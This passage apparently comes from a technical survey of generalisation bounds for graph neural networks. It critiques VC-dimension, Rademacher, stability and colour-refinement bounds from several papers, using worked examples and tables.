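Esser and colleagues study networks whose diffusion matrix T is either the adjacency matrix with self-loops (plain sums) or its normalised version. For linear GNNs, which have no activation function, they state that the VC dimension is the smallest of the rank of T, the number of attributes q and the smallest hidden width.

Without activations or biases, L layers reduce to TᴸXw, where X holds the attributes and w is a vector of q numbers. The possible outputs form a linear space whose dimension is at most q and at most the rank of T. Such a space can shatter only as many nodes as it has dimensions, which gives the first two limits. On a complete graph with self-loops, the rank is 1, since every node receives the same sum and therefore the same label. The hidden width does not belong in the formula, because the product of the weight matrices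 can equal any vector w even if a hidden layer has width 1.

For ReLU networks, they give an upper bound equal to the smaller of the rank of T and the width of the last hidden layer. Because the last layer also multiplies by T, the rank limit holds, except that a bias can add 1. The width limit does not hold, because earlier layers can adapt the last layer's input. For example, on a graph without edges, a network with a wide first hidden layer and a last hidden layer of width 1 can give any labels to nodes with distinct attributes.

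Their main conclusion depends only on the rank. On typical random graphs the rank is of order n, so the VC bound on the gap is of order √(n log m/m), which is vacuous because n is larger than m. With 140 labels, their inequality is already vacuous for a VC dimension of 3. The bound gets worse as the graph grows and is useless on most real graphs. The rank is the same with and without normalisation, so the VC bound cannot show a benefit from normalising.

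### What the block model adds

The transductive bound replaces the rank with two other properties of the graph. The first is ‖T‖_∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of T, which is Δ + 1 for plain sums and 1 for the normalised matrix on a regular graph. The second is κ, the length of the longest column of TX. Each column holds one attribute after aggregation, with an entry for every node. If ω limits the row sums of the weight matrices and β the size of the biases, the complexity of a ReLU network is at most

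$$\frac{2\beta n^2}{m(n-m)}\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\big(2\omega\|T\|_\infty\big)^i+\omega\sqrt{\frac2q}\,\big(2\omega\|T\|_\infty\big)^L\kappa\sqrt{\log n}.$$

The quantity κ measures how well the attributes fit the graph. On a ring of 100 nodes with normalised aggregation, an attribute that equals 1 at every node stays the same, so its column has length 10. An attribute that alternates between 1 and −1 shrinks to a third of its size, because each node averages its value with those of two neighbours of opposite sign, and its column has length 3.3.

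To study this fit, Esser and colleagues use a stochastic block model, a random graph with two planted communities. Two nodes are joined with probability a if they belong to the same community and with a smaller probability b otherwise. The attributes come from two Gaussian clusters, which need not coincide with the communities. A number Γ between 0 and n measures the overlap. They derive the following growth rates for κ:

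| Graph | Plain sums | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (a and b fixed) | n | √(log n) |
| Sparse (a and b of order log n/n) | √(n log n) | √n |

Normalisation also reduces the factor per layer from about na to about √(a/b), so increasing the graph size loosens the bound much less. But the rate √(log n) assumes that Γ stays bounded as the graph grows. If the communities match the clusters, Γ equals n. Every node then keeps a fixed fraction of its cluster's signal, so κ grows as √n on dense graphs too.

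A more serious problem is that the bound does not approach zero when m and n grow together. The factor n²/(m(n − m)) is never below 4, and the second term does not contain m. This weakness comes from the proof. For one layer without biases whose absolute weights sum to at most ω, the definition gives a complexity of order

$$\omega\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log q}{m(n-m)}}.$$

If κ grows as √n and few nodes have labels, this is of order √(log q/m), and graph size drops out.

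Since the published bound exceeds 1, Esser and colleagues compare only its trends with experiments. Their random graphs have 500 nodes and 100 labels by default. The measured generalisation error stays roughly constant as n varies, and falls sharply with the first additional labels before levelling off. The error also increases with Γ, as the bound predicts. They suggest that a poorer match between graph and attributes may prevent overfitting. A good match can also lower the training error, so it is not necessarily a disadvantage.

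### Stability and the largest eigenvalue

Another approach asks how much a trained network would change if one training example were different. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply it to a single layer trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time. A training algorithm has uniform stability s if replacing any one example changes the expected loss on any node by at most 2s. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most

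$$2s+(4ms+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

To find s, they compare two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same order of examples, except that one example differs. Let λ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of T and η the learning rate, and set the constants for the activation and loss to 1. A step on a shared example increases the distance between the two sets of weights by at most a factor of 1 + ηλ². A step on the differing example can add 2ηλ, but it occurs with probability only 1/m. After k steps this gives

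$$s\le\frac{(1+\eta\lambda^2)^k-1}{m}.$$

The stability bound shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of labels, but grows exponentially with the number of training steps. With 140 labels, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.83 after 100 steps and about 9,000 after 1,000.

The bound does not depend on graph size if λ does not, as with the normalised matrix. Verma and Zhang conclude that plain sums lack this stability because their largest eigenvalue grows with the graph. In fact, it grows if the degrees do, and on a ring of any size it stays at 2. In their experiments on real graphs, unnormalised filters had significantly larger generalisation gaps and less stable weights.

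The proof requires an activation with a smooth derivative, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that each node, together with its neighbours, is an independent draw, so it does not account for the overlap between neighbourhoods.

### Upper and lower bounds for one hidden layer

Lv (2021), in *Generalization bounds for graph convolutional neural networks via Rademacher complexity*, adds a hidden layer and drops the dependence on training time. The analysis assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours, so that each aggregates Δ + 1 vectors, including its own. If the weight norms and attribute lengths are constants, the complexity is at most of order

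$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\Delta+1}{m}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{\Delta+1}\max_v|T_{v,j}|,$$

where T_{v,j} is the weight that node v gives to the jth vector it aggregates. The bound depends on the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix but not separately on the width.

On regular graphs of fixed degree, the bound is of order 1/√m and does not depend on graph size. On random graphs whose degrees grow as log n, the bound for plain sums is of order (log n)^(5/2)/√m. This grows slowly with graph size, and going from a thousand nodes to a million multiplies it by 5.7. For a filter that averages over the neighbours and adds the node's own vector, Lv gives (log n)^(3/2)/√m. This rate does not account for each neighbour's weight in the average, which is only about 1/Δ. With the weights included, the bound depends on neither graph size nor degree, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest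 of them.

Lv also proves a lower bound, using a linear activation and identical attributes at every node. For plain sums on a regular graph, the lower bound grows as (Δ + 1)²/√m and the upper bound as (Δ + 1)^(5/2)/√m. An earlier form of the upper bound, which uses the lengths of the aggregated vectors instead of λ, matches the lower bound up to a constant in this case. In general, the two bounds match only when a minimum over the neighbours in one equals a maximum in the other. Lv's lower bound, like Ju and colleagues' for deep networks, concerns the scores and not the error rate.

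Lv obtains a generalisation bound by inserting the complexity into the standard inequality for independent examples, although Lv notes that the nodes of one graph are not independent. The inequality's last term is √(2 log(2/δ)/n), where n is the total number of nodes, even though only m of them have labels. On Cora this term is 0.05, but it would be 0.23 if n were the 140 labelled nodes.

### Additional layers

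Zhou and Wang concluded in 2021 that the generalisation error of graph convolutional networks may grow with the number of layers. In *Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues extended Verma and Zhang's stability analysis to deep networks and found that the generalisation gap still shrinks as 1/√m if the filter's largest absolute eigenvalue, λ, does not depend on graph size. This eigenvalue matters more in deeper networks because each layer can contribute another factor of λ, as in the PAC-Bayesian bounds, unless normalisation keeps λ at 1.

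The transductive bound grows exponentially with depth unless ω is small enough to offset ‖T‖_∞. In Esser and colleagues' experiments on the block model and Cora, the generalisation error rises markedly over the first three layers and then more slowly. They note that the errors are bounded, so they could not keep growing exponentially, and suggest that a better bound will need a proof that does not work layer by layer.

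They also analyse residual connections, which mix a fraction α of the original attributes into every layer. Their bound decreases as α increases, provided the biases and attributes have the same size limit. The measured errors follow the same order and are lowest for networks that retain most of the original attributes. The theorem contains the factor 1 − α only once in each term, but the update applies it at every layer. Including it at every layer would reduce the factor per layer from 2ω‖T‖_∞ to 2(1 − α)ω‖T‖_∞. For example, setting α = ½ would reduce a factor of 1.8 to 0.9, which would stop the exponential growth.

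### A large VC dimension with few labels

The VC dimension can be very large in a problem that gradient descent solves with few labels. In *Joint Edge-Model Sparse Learning Is Provably Efficient for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron takes the maximum over a node's neighbours. Each node's attributes are a noisy copy of one of F orthogonal vectors, called patterns. One pattern marks the positive class, another the negative class, and the rest are irrelevant. A node's label depends on which of the two class patterns occurs at the node or among its neighbours.

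In the designated-node setting of 2018, the VC dimension is provably at least 2^(F/2 − 1). The proof groups the irrelevant patterns into F/2 − 1 pairs and gives each node one neighbour per pair, which carries either the first or the second pattern. With F = 8, there are three pairs and eight possible neighbourhoods. The network has one neuron for each neighbourhood, which responds to every neighbourhood except the one with the opposite choice in all three pairs. Finding output weights that produce any desired outputs means solving a system of eight linear equations, which always has a solution, so the network shatters the set of eight neighbourhoods.

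This lower bound does not depend on graph size, although the graphs need enough neighbours to hold all the pairs. It does not depend on depth either, since the network always has one hidden layer. The exponential growth comes from the network's width. With F = 200, a value used in the paper's experiments, the construction needs 2⁹⁹ neurons, and the network has more parameters than examples it shatters.

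The main theorem shows that if the noise is below 1/F, gradient descent can reach zero test error with a number of labels that grows as F², up to a logarithmic factor. The hidden layer needs somewhat more than F² neurons. The result depends on the neighbourhood size, but the number of nodes does not appear in it. If the network samples r neighbours per node and finds a class pattern among them with probability α, it needs about r²/α² times as many labels. When only one neighbour carries the class pattern, sampling uniformly does not reduce the number of labels, because α falls in proportion to r and r²/α² stays the same. Sampling that favours the informative neighbours does reduce it.

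On the citation network Citeseer, removing edges and neurons reduced the test error from 30.4 per cent with 120 labels to 28.7 per cent with 96.

### Counting edges

In *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that edges cause overfitting. Their measure of structural complexity, written η_E here, is the number of non-zero entries in the normalised matrix T. Each edge counts twice and each node once, for its self-loop, which gives a total of 13,566 for Cora. For networks that learn how much attention to give each neighbour, they count only attention weights above a chosen threshold.

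For a two-layer graph convolutional network, let B₁ and B₂ limit the weight norms, B_x the attribute lengths and C the slope of the loss. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+\frac{2CB_1B_2B_x\,\eta_E}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At a fixed average degree, η_E is proportional to n, so doubling the size of the graph doubles the main term of the formula. With all constants set to 1, that term is about 2,300 on Cora with 140 labels.

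The proof first reaches a bound containing the squared spectral norm of T, which the paper notes is 1, and the last step replaces this 1 with the much larger η_E. The proof therefore does not show that the gap has to depend on the number of edges. Without the last step, the main term on Cora would be 0.17. The proof also counts only m attribute vectors where the matrix has n, and correcting this raises the value to 0.74. The correction introduces a dependence on graph size of √n/m, but this can be avoided on regular graphs, because the aggregated vectors at the m labelled nodes have norm at most B_x. Wang and colleagues, like Lv, use the inequality for independent examples, even though they call their complexity transductive.

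The experiment varies the number of edges used in aggregation. It tests a convolutional network, an attention network and a graph transformer on three datasets each, and measures the absolute difference between test and training error. In most settings, the difference increases with the number of edges. This supports a link between the number of edges and overfitting, but it does not test the effect of graph size, since the nodes stay the same.

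Wang and colleagues also propose a penalty on aggregation between nodes of different classes, using predicted classes where labels are missing. It raises the convolutional network's accuracy from 81.5 to 82.9 per cent on Cora and from 71.4 to 74.8 per cent on Citeseer. Accuracy fell when they removed the class information from the penalty, so the improvement may depend more on which edges lose influence than on how many do.

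## VC dimension measured by what colour refinement can distinguish, 2023 to 2024

A GNN cannot shatter a set of graphs if colour refinement fails to distinguish two of them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proved that, for graph classification with GNNs of unlimited width, this is the only obstacle to shattering.

### An exact value for networks of unlimited width

Morris and colleagues consider graphs with at most n nodes whose attributes are all 0 or 1. They show that the VC dimension of L-layer GNNs with unrestricted width is exactly N_L, the largest number of these graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart from one another.

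It cannot be larger, because any N_L + 1 graphs include two that L rounds do not separate. This half of the proof holds for every choice of aggregation, activation and readout. For the other half, take N_L graphs that L rounds do separate. A single network can produce every labelling of them:

- Its L layers carry out colour refinement on all the graphs at once, so that two nodes get equal vectors only if they have the same colour.
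- The sum readout and a further linear step turn each graph's colours, with their frequencies, into a whole number that no other graph in the set shares.
- For each graph in the set, two threshold units test whether this number is at least, and at most, that graph's own number. A third unit combines the tests and outputs 1 for that graph only.
- The final weight attached to this third unit is the label the graph should receive.

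Changing only the final weights produces all the labellings. The network effectively acts as a lookup table with one entry per graph, and its width can reach 2nN_L. N_L is finite only if the attributes are discrete, since even one-node graphs with a single real-valued attribute give infinitely many distinguishable inputs.

The theorem also shows how depth affects the VC dimension. There are 52 graphs with at most five nodes and no attributes. Without any layers, the readout can only count nodes, so the VC dimension is 5. One round colours each node by its degree, and the 52 graphs have 49 different lists of degrees. For example, a path of five nodes has the same degrees as a triangle with a separate edge: 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. The second round separates these two graphs because the ends of the path are next to nodes of degree 2, while the ends of the separate edge are next to each other. Two rounds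 separate all 52 graphs, so a third layer does not increase the VC dimension.

| Layers | VC dimension, up to 5 nodes | Approximate growth for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | n |
| 1 | 49 | 4ⁿ/n^(3/4) |
| 2 | 52 | at least as fast as with 1 layer |
| 3 or more | 52 | 2^(n²/2) |

For one layer, the growth rate is, up to a constant factor, the number of possible degree lists, which is given in *Counting graphic sequences via integrated random walks* (2023). For three layers, it follows from how colour refinement behaves on random graphs. On almost all graphs, colour refinement gives every node a different colour, as *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) recounts, and it needs only two rounds. After the third round, each node's colour identifies its neighbours, so the colours together determine the whole graph. The VC dimension with three layers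 is therefore close to the total number of graphs, which is 2 to the power of about n²/2 according to *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010). Further layers can raise it only by a fraction that vanishes as n grows.

Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, prove that for infinitely many n, some graph with n vertices needs n − 1 rounds before its colouring is stable. The VC dimension depends instead on how many rounds colour refinement needs to distinguish two graphs. Krebs and Verbitsky constructed pairs that need about n − 8√n rounds. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, show that no pair needs n − 1 rounds when n is at least 3. For graphs without attributes, the VC dimension therefore stops growing by layer n − 2, but it can still increase at a depth not far below that.

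The exact value is of little use as a guarantee. Graphs with 20 nodes have about 10 billion different degree lists, and there are about 6 × 10³⁸ graphs of that size. N_L is also an upper bound for narrower networks, but it is useful only for very small graphs. For example, there are 288,266 graphs with at most nine nodes and no attributes, so no GNN of any size has a VC dimension larger than that on them.

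### Counting distinguishable graphs in the sample

A real collection contains only some of the possible graphs. Carrasco, Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, therefore count how many groups colour refinement finds among the m training graphs, where two graphs belong to the same group if it cannot separate them. With c groups, the empirical Rademacher complexity satisfies

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\sqrt{\frac cm}.$$

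The bound holds because the network gives all graphs in a group the same output, so it matches random signs best by following the majority sign in each group. In a group of k graphs, the absolute value of the sum of the signs is about √k on average. Summing these values over the c groups gives at most √(cm), with equality when all groups have the same size, and dividing by m gives the bound.

With 10,000 training graphs in 100 groups, the bound is 0.1 for every GNN, regardless of width, depth and graph size. Real datasets rarely have so few groups for their size. On ENZYMES, a dataset of 600 protein graphs, Morris and colleagues counted 595 groups after one round of colour refinement, so the bound is almost 1.

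Some GNNs use stronger tests than colour refinement, for instance by colouring pairs of nodes or counting small subgraphs. Both papers extend their results to these networks. A stronger test separates more graphs, which increases N_L and c. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that greater expressive power weakens generalisation guarantees. This is correct for the guarantees, but the measured generalisation gap need not grow with expressive power, and some margin results suggest the opposite. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) leaves open whether such bounds are tight enough to guide network design.

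### Fixed width and the colour count

Networks used in practice are far too narrow to store a separate output for every graph. For the standard layer with fixed width d and an activation made of p polynomial pieces, Morris and colleagues bound the VC dimension in terms of the number of parameters P, the number of layers L and the largest number of colours in any one graph, u.

| Pieces of the activation | Upper bound |
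|---|---|
| Constant, as in a step function | O(P log(puP)) |
| Linear, as in ReLU (p = 2) | O(LP log(puP)) |
| Polynomials of degree r > 1 | O(LP log(puP) + L²P log r) |

The number of nodes does not appear in the bound because nodes of the same colour have equal vectors in every layer, so we only have to compute one vector per colour in each layer. In a star with 99 leaves and no attributes, all the leaves have the same colour. We can replace the star with a centre that receives the leaf's vector 99 times and a single leaf that receives the centre's vector once. The readout then adds the centre's vector to 99 times the leaf's. The output is the same, but the computation involves two nodes instead of 100.

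In a regular graph without attributes, all nodes keep the same colour, so u = 1. A regular graph of degree 3 reduces to a single node that receives its own vector three times, and the number of nodes in the original graph affects only the factor in the readout. Almost all random graphs have u = n, so merging does not make them smaller.

The proof counts regions of the parameter space layer by layer, using a method that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2019 for ordinary networks. For a sample of m graphs, each layer has at most umd units after merging. In the first layer, the input to each unit is a linear function of that layer's parameters, and the unit moves to a different piece of its activation where this function crosses a breakpoint. These crossings divide the parameter space into regions. Inside each region, every unit stays on one piece, so the layer's outputs are polynomials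 in the parameters, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

In each layer, the number of regions is at most roughly

$$\Big(\frac{\text{number of crossing surfaces}}{\text{number of parameters}}\Big)^{\text{number of parameters}}.$$

The number of units, which depends on u, appears only in the base, so the VC bound grows with its logarithm. The exponent explains the factor L for ReLU. The outputs of layer t depend on all the parameters up to that layer, about tP/L, and summing over all layers gives about LP/2. If the activation is piecewise constant, each layer receives fixed inputs within a region, so only its own parameters count and the total is P.

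The 2018 bound for piecewise polynomial activations was O(P²n log n), although for the fixed-point model. Most of the improvement comes from counting layer by layer, which would give log n even without merging. Merging then replaces log n by log u. The constants in the proof show how little this second step changes. For five ReLU layers of width 64, with 41,345 parameters, they give:

| Colour count u | Bound on the VC dimension |
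|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 million |
| 20 | 3.24 million |
| 40 | 3.37 million |
| 1,000 | 3.99 million |

Doubling the colour count from 20 to 40 raises the bound by 4 per cent, whereas doubling the number of nodes multiplies the Pfaffian bound for sigmoidal networks by almost four. D'Inverno and colleagues later brought the colour count into bounds for sigmoidal networks too. All the values in the table are larger than the 1.3 million obtained by counting the possible networks with 32-bit parameters. With u = 20, the VC inequality is vacuous for fewer than about 17 million training graphs.

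Regular graphs that all have the same degree show how loose the bound can be. The network gives every node in these graphs the same vector, so with a linear final step the score is a constant times the number of nodes, plus a bias. So it can only separate graphs above some size from those below it. Its VC dimension on these graphs is 2 for any width and depth, while the bound for u = 1 is 2.66 million.

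### An infinite VC dimension from node degrees

When the width is unlimited, the VC dimension grows with N_L, so it is infinite if graphs can have any size. Morris and colleagues proved that the same is true at fixed width. Like Koiran and Sontag's lower bound for recurrent networks, their proof stores the labels as binary digits of a weight and uses the input to select a digit, a technique known as bit extraction. Their network has two layers of width two, and shattering b graphs takes graphs of roughly 8ᵇ nodes. (The main text gives the order as 2ᵇ, but the construction in the appendix is larger.)

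Daniëls and Geerts (2024), in *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, found a simpler construction with one layer of width one. Every node starts with the number 1, and the layer and readout compute

$$h_v=f(\gamma-\deg v),\qquad \text{score}=\sum_v h_v,$$

where γ is the only weight that varies. The activation f is zero except for a triangular peak between −3 and −1, with height 1 at −2. If γ is a whole number, h_v is 1 when v has exactly γ + 2 neighbours and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the number of nodes of degree γ + 2.

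To shatter two graphs, let graph 1 have two main nodes, of degrees 3 and 5, and let graph 2 have two, of degrees 4 and 5. All their neighbours are leaves, whose degree of 1 never matches γ + 2, which is at least 2.

| γ | Degree that counts | Score of graph 1 | Score of graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The four values of γ give all four labellings, because the last binary digit of γ is the label of graph 1 and the digit before it is the label of graph 2.

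For b graphs, γ runs from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1. Graph j has a main node of degree a + 2 for every number a in this range whose jth binary digit, counted from the right, is 1. Graph j therefore contains a matching node exactly when the jth digit of γ is 1. This works for any b, so the VC dimension is infinite.

The graphs have to be very large, however. Each has 2^(b−1) main nodes, and the main nodes of graph b have the highest degrees, from 2^(b−1) + 2 to 2ᵇ + 1. Adding up the main nodes and their leaves gives

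$$2^{b-2}\big(3\cdot2^{b-1}+5\big)\approx\tfrac38\cdot4^b$$

nodes. The number of graphs this construction shatters is thus only about half the binary logarithm of n.

Arranging the neighbours differently roughly doubles that number. The main nodes share 2ᵇ + 3 auxiliary nodes instead of each having its own leaves. The auxiliary nodes are all joined to one another, and each main node is connected to as many of them as its degree requires. Each auxiliary node has at least 2ᵇ + 2 neighbours, too many to match any γ in the range. The graphs then need only 1.5 · 2ᵇ + 3 nodes.

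| Graphs shattered | Nodes, separate leaves | Nodes, shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 1,616 | 99 |
| 10 | 394,496 | 1,539 |
| 20 | 412 billion | 1.6 million |

Daniëls and Geerts' graphs have u = 2ᵇ colours, and GNNs can shatter log₂ u of them. For a fixed number of parameters and layers, the upper bound also grows as log u, so its dependence on u cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, as Vasileiou and colleagues note. The construction does not show that the factor LP is tight, because it uses one layer and a constant number of parameters.

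### One parameter and a sine wave

The triangular activation is unusual. Bravo and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that analytic activations, which have a convergent power series around every point, give very narrow networks great expressive power. If such an activation is not a polynomial, GNNs of width one can separate everything that colour refinement separates, on graphs of any size. Earlier constructions needed a width that grew with n. Daniëls and Geerts asked whether these small networks also have a small VC dimension and found that they need not. With a sine activation, a network with a single parameter γ has infinite VC dimension. It computes

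$$\text{score}=\sum_v\sin\Big(\frac\pi2\,(1+\deg v)\,\gamma\Big).$$

The labels x₁, …, x_b are now the base-4 digits of γ, so γ = x₁/4 + x₂/16 + … + x_b/4ᵇ. In graph j, one special node has degree 4ʲ − 1 and all the others have degree 4^(b+1) − 1. For the others, the sine's argument is a multiple of 2π, so they contribute nothing. For the special node, multiplying γ by 4ʲ moves the digit x_j to just before the point. The digits to its left add multiples of 2π to the argument, which don't change the sine. The digit x_j adds π/2 if it is 1, and the digits to its right add at most π/6 in total. The score is therefore at least 0.86 if x_j is 1 and at most 0.5 if it is 0.

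For b = 2, both graphs have 66 nodes. The special node has 3 neighbours in graph 1 and 15 in graph 2, and the scores are:

| γ | Labels | Score of graph 1 | Score of graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 0, 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5/16 | 1, 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

In general the graphs have 4^(b+1) + 2 nodes, so this lower bound also grows only as half the binary logarithm of n.

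The construction is a graph version of the one-parameter class sign(sin(tx)). The theorem is stated for analytic activations in general, but its proof uses only the sine. With tanh in the same one-parameter network, every term of the score increases with γ. As γ grows, each graph's label can change only once, from 0 to 1, and the labels change in a fixed order, so the VC dimension is 1 on graphs of any size.

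### What an infinite VC dimension implies

If the VC dimension is infinite, the converse of the VC guarantee implies that no fixed number of training graphs is enough to guarantee generalisation for every distribution. Based on their results, Daniëls and Geerts suggest that even the simplest GNNs may have an inherently limited ability to generalise.

That conclusion is too strong for graphs of limited size. Consider again the network with the triangular activation. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, the score of each graph is a linear function of γ, so it crosses the threshold at most once. For graphs of at most n nodes, only n + 1 such intervals matter, and m graphs can therefore receive at most (n + 1)m + 1 labellings. Comparing this with 2ᵐ gives an upper limit on the VC dimension, and the construction with shared neighbours gives a lower one:

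| Largest graph | VC dimension | Bound on the gap, 10,000 training graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes | 6 to 9 | 0.13 |
| 1 million nodes | 19 to 24 | 0.20 |

A network with "infinite" VC dimension thus has a useful guarantee even for graphs of a million nodes. If the graphs come from a single distribution with no size limit, the generalisation gap still shrinks as the training set grows, because all but a small fraction of the graphs are smaller than some fixed size. The number of training graphs needed depends on the distribution.

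With finite precision, the VC dimension also cannot exceed the total number of bits in the weights. Both constructions shatter b graphs using a weight whose length is proportional to b, so the VC dimension of these networks grows linearly with the number of bits. This shows that the bound can be nearly exact for networks with very few parameters, but not that a large network comes close to it.

Morris and colleagues see the link between precision and VC dimension as another reason to store weights with fewer bits. Going from 32 to 16 bits halves the counting bound, but for the network with 41,345 parameters the bound is still about 660,000, which is too large for most graph datasets. They also acknowledge that VC bounds do not explain how networks with more parameters than training examples generalise after gradient descent. The shattering proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient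 descent may never find them. With the triangular activation, for instance, the gradient is zero whenever no node has a degree close to γ + 2, so gradient descent would leave γ unchanged.

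## Depth and graph size in VC bounds for layered networks with smooth activations, 2024

The colour-count bound of Morris and colleagues covers piecewise polynomial activations, so it excludes tanh, the logistic sigmoid and the arctangent. For these, the only VC bound was a 2018 result for the fixed-point model, which has no separate layers. In 2024, D'Inverno and colleagues applied the same component-counting proof to networks with L layers. Their bound grows faster with depth than with graph size.

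### What a layer adds

In the proof's system of equations, layer t of the standard network contributes

$$h_v^{(t)}-\sigma\Big(W_1^{(t)}h_v^{(t-1)}+W_2^{(t)}\sum_w m_{vw}\,h_w^{(t-1)}+b^{(t)}\Big)=0$$

for every node v, where m_vw is 1 if v and w are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each vector has d coordinates, so another layer adds nd equations and nd sigmoids. It also adds 2d² + d parameters. The degrees of the equations stay the same, because the previous layer's outputs enter as variables.

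The readout has one more sigmoid, which brings the number of computation units to H = Lnd + 1. For the logistic sigmoid, the theorem is

$$D\le P^2H^2+2PH\log_2(16P)+2P\log_2 9+P\big(16+2\log_2(Lnd+nq+1)\big).$$

The first term dominates the bound. For the five-layer network of width 64, with 41,345 parameters and graphs of up to 20 nodes, the first term is about 7 × 10¹⁶, and the other terms add up to about 10¹⁰. The bound for a ReLU network of the same size on the same graphs is about 3 million.

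Tanh has the same bound as the logistic sigmoid. The arctangent needs two functions in its Pfaffian chain, which doubles the chain's length and quadruples the leading term of the bound. A more general theorem allows any Pfaffian functions for the update, aggregation and readout, but not the maximum over neighbours, which is not smooth.

### The rates for graph size, depth and width

Substituting H makes the leading term about P²L²n²d². From it, D'Inverno and colleagues read off separate rates of n², L⁴, d⁶, q² and P⁴.

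The number of nodes n appears only in H, so the bound grows as n². H is proportional to the depth L, and so is P when every layer has its own matrices, so the bound grows with depth as L² · L² = L⁴. If all layers shared their matrices, P would not grow with depth and the bound would grow as L², like the k² rate for recurrent networks on sequences of length k.

The rate d⁶ conflicts with an assumption in the same theorem. In their preprint, D'Inverno and colleagues assume that each update, aggregation and readout function has O(d) parameters, which would make P of order Ld and the leading term of order d⁴. The journal version keeps both the assumption and the d⁶ rate, and Vasileiou and colleagues repeat both in their survey. The rate d⁶ is correct for the standard network, which has two d × d matrices per layer according to the appendix of the journal version. P therefore grows as d², and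 P²H² grows as d⁴ · d² = d⁶. The rate d⁴ would apply to, for example, a network with diagonal weight matrices.

The table shows the effect of doubling each quantity, starting from the five-layer network above. The attribute vectors have the same width as the hidden vectors.

| Change | P | H | Leading term | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41,345 | 6,401 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| n from 20 to 40 | 41,345 | 12,801 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
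| L from 5 to 10 | 82,625 | 12,801 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| d from 64 to 128 | 164,609 | 12,801 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 63 |

The last factor approaches 64 for wide networks. It drops to 51 if the hidden vectors double in width while the attributes stay at 64, because the first layer's matrices then only double in size. The number of training graphs needed for the same guarantee grows by the same factors.

The rate P⁴ holds when the extra parameters come from extra layers. When they come from greater width, d grows only as √P and the bound grows as P³, in agreement with d⁶. One can also fix the number of parameters and make the network deeper and narrower. Since P is about 2d²L, the leading term equals roughly P³Ln²/2, which is only proportional to L. The ReLU bound, O(LP log(puP)), is also nearly proportional to L at fixed P. Most of the L⁴ therefore reflects the size of the deeper network. (D'Inverno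 and colleagues' own comparison lists the piecewise polynomial bound without its factor L, which is correct only for piecewise constant activations.)

### Colours in place of nodes

As in the ReLU bound, nodes of the same colour can share one set of variables in each layer. Let C₀ be the initial number of colours in a graph, and C₁ the number of colours summed over the rounds. This sharing reduces the number of units from Lnd + 1 to C₁d + 1, and the leading term becomes P²(C₁d + 1)². The bound is quadratic in C₁. C₀ appears separately only in the number of equations, which enters the bound through its logarithm.

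The proof as written counts the merged nodes only in the readout, but the sum over neighbours has to count them too. Letting m_vw be a count instead of 0 or 1 fixes this without changing the bound.

Colour refinement on a path of five nodes gives 2, 3 and 3 colours in its first three rounds. For a three-layer network, C₁ = 8 therefore replaces Ln = 15, which reduces the leading term to about 28 per cent of its previous value. For a five-layer network on a star with 99 leaves, C₁ = 10 replaces Ln = 500, and the term falls by a factor of about 2,500. The reduction is much smaller for molecules. D'Inverno and colleagues divided the molecules in the NCI1 dataset into four groups by their number of nodes per colour, and no molecule in the first three groups had more than 1.44 nodes per colour.

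The logarithmic rate for C₀ holds only while C₁ stays fixed. Colour refinement splits colours but never merges them, so every round has at least C₀ colours and C₁ is at least LC₀. Adding initial colours eventually increases C₁, and from then on the bound grows quadratically.

Doubling the number of colours in every round multiplies the sigmoidal bound by four but barely changes the ReLU bound. The ReLU bound depends on the logarithm of the number of units, while the sigmoidal bound depends on the square of the Pfaffian chain's length, which is set by the number of units. No one has shown that a network's equations can produce nearly as many separate pieces as the Pfaffian count allows. D'Inverno and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference may come from the mathematics used to derive the bounds rather than the networks themselves.

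### A case where the quadratic rate is far too high

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, a 2025 paper on periodic activations, cites a VC-dimension bound for two-layer sigmoidal networks with whole-number inputs that is proportional to the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the fact that discrete inputs allow better bounds for two-layer networks. Whole-number inputs help because a change of variables turns the sigmoid into a ratio of polynomials. If x is a whole number and y = e^(−θ), then e^(−θx) = yˣ, so the sigmoid of θx is 1/(1 + yˣ).

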